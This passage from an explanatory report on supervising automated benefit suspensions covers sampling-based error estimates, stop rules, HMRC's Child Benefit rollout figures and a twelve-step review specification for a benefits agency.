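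Finding no errors in a random sample limits how high the error rate is likely to be, but does not show that it is zero. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so statisticians use 3 ÷ n as the upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence. After 300 cases with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 wrong decisions a day for an agency that makes 10,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the agency would need 3,000 cases with no errors.

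Measuring the catch rate by random sampling takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, officials would have to redo about 36,900 decisions to find 369 errors. An agency needs both methods.

The sample should include claims that the rule never flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on SNAP, the US food benefit, and counted how many of the jurisdictions that run it would meet an error target. When people reviewed only the cases an AI had flagged, 17 met the target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors in those cases, and 21 if they corrected all of them. When agencies also did ordinary reviews, 24 met the target even if reviewers corrected only 60%. In this simulation, reviewing cases beyond those flagged helped more jurisdictions meet the target than correcting every error in the flagged cases. The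 result depends on the simulation's assumptions about which errors an AI can detect.

Neither method will reveal that a rule misstates the law if every official shares the mistake, so a lawyer still has to compare the rule with the statute.

### When to stop the system

Measurements protect people only if bad results lead to action. A stop rule sets out in advance which figure will be used to decide when to suspend the automation, the level that triggers suspension, and who can restart it. Without a stop rule, managers have to decide during a crisis, when stopping means admitting a mistake and losing the savings they promised.

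Suppose an agency will tolerate errors in up to 5% of its suspensions, and re-decides a sample of 50 each month. It could pause the system if six or more in a sample were wrong.

| True share of wrong suspensions | Chance of a pause in any month |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 95% |

At this level the agency would rarely stop a system that meets its standard and would almost always stop a very bad one within a month. An error rate of 10% could take several months to detect. Pausing at four errors would catch it sooner but cause more false alarms. The right level depends on how much harm a wrong suspension does compared with a month's delay in recovering overpayments.

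Deciding cases again takes weeks, so the agency also needs a faster signal. During its first Child Benefit rollout, HMRC had one in the number of calls from claimants as a share of open enquiries, which appears in the National Audit Office's weekly figures.

| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 4% |
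| 22 September | 2,520 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 16% |

HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, but that doesn't explain why calls rose as a share of enquiries. HMRC realised in mid-October that it had to act, yet it opened almost 6,000 more enquiries in the table's last two weeks. If it had paused new enquiries as soon as the share passed 12%, it would have stopped after the week of 29 September and avoided about 14,200 suspensions, or 60% of the total. That threshold is easy to choose with hindsight. The share had already reached 10% in August, when there were far fewer cases, and people who really have moved abroad also phone.

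Complaints about Child Benefit did not increase and so gave no warning, but the count covered all 6.9 million claimants. HMRC also had no targets for claimants' experience and could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore someone's payments.

The restart in March 2026 was much more careful. HMRC limited itself to 50 new enquiries a week and raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. Until the end of June, a separate team was to check the handling of every case, and staff phoned and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. A new working group led by directors decides when to take on more cases.

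A small number of enquiries is enough to reveal a serious problem. At the first rollout's rate, a week's 50 enquiries would have included about 30 eligible families. HMRC also started slowly in 2025, with about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, before increasing the weekly number fivefold. A slow start helps only if someone has to examine the results before the number of enquiries increases.

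The National Audit Office says that the working group will base its decisions on performance, but does not give a performance level at which HMRC would have to stop. That leaves the group free to explain away a bad month. A better rule would pause the system automatically at a set level and require a decision only to restart it. The person who makes that decision should not be responsible for the savings target.

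### A specification for benefit suspensions

The following design is for Dana's agency, which runs 10,000 claims a month through its earnings match. The rule flags 400 of them, including 100 that the agency has paid correctly. The numbers are starting points that the agency should adjust once it has its own measurements.

1. Before launch, a lawyer compares the rule with the statute. The agency then runs the rule for three months without letting it affect anyone's payments.
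2. When the rule flags a claim, the payments continue. The agency asks the claimant about the specific conflict, for example "Which weeks did your two April payments cover?", and allows a month for a reply by phone, text or post.
3. An official reviews every flagged claim, along with 60 unflagged claims that the software picks at random. The screen shows six months of records and the claimant's reply, but hides the system's result.
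4. The official records a decision and the fact that supports it. The screen then reveals the system's result, and the official can look again, phone the claimant or employer, and revise the decision with a reason.
5. One official can cancel a flag. If a suspension would put someone's rent at risk, or if the claimant has not replied, a second official must reach the same decision without seeing the first one's answer.
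6. No official reviews more than 25 cases a day. If the queue grows, payments continue and the agency flags fewer claims.
7. Officials spend half a day a month calculating earnings without the software. Managers may not set targets for agreement or use an official's override rate to judge their work.
8. Each month the agency plants 31 cases with errors and ten odd but correct ones. This gives 372 errors a year, enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within five points.
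9. A separate team decides 50 suspensions again each month, chosen at random, without seeing the original outcome. It restores the payments at once if a suspension was wrong.
10. If officials cancel three flags for the same reason in a month, the rule's owner has ten working days to correct the rule or justify it in writing. Flags of that kind can't lead to a suspension in the meantime, and the owner looks for past cases.
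11. New suspensions stop automatically if six of the 50 are wrong, if calls exceed 12% of open cases in any week, or if officials catch fewer than half of the 93 errors planted over a quarter. Only the head of claimant services can restart them, after publishing the cause and the repair.
12. Every quarter the agency publishes the catch rate, the wrongful change rate, the share of suspensions that were wrong and the average time it took to restore payments.

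Asking the claimant first is probably the most important step. Suppose officials had only the files, caught 60% of the 100 wrong flags and wrongly cancelled 5% of the 300 right ones. Of the 325 resulting suspensions, 40 (12%) would be wrong, and the stop rule would pause the system in more than half of all months. If claimants' replies instead settled 75 of the wrong flags, including Dana's, those claimants' payments would never stop. If officials then caught 60% of the other 25, ten of 295 suspensions would be wrong, or about 3%.

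| Monthly work | Number | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 400 | 12 minutes | 80 |
| Random unflagged claims | 60 | 12 minutes | 12 |
| Second readings (estimate) | 60 | 12 minutes | 12 |
| Planted cases | 41 | 12 minutes | 8 |
| Cases decided again | 50 | 20 minutes | 17 |
| Practice for three officials | 3 | 3¾ hours | 11 |
| Total | | | 140 |

The review takes 140 hours a month, about twice as long as checking the 400 flags for ten minutes each. At £25 an hour it costs £3,500 a month, not counting the lawyer, the software or the people who answer the phones. The 300 real overpayments, at £200 each, cost the agency £60,000 a month, so the review could easily pay for itself. An agency with less money to spend should flag fewer claims and keep the twelve-minute reviews.
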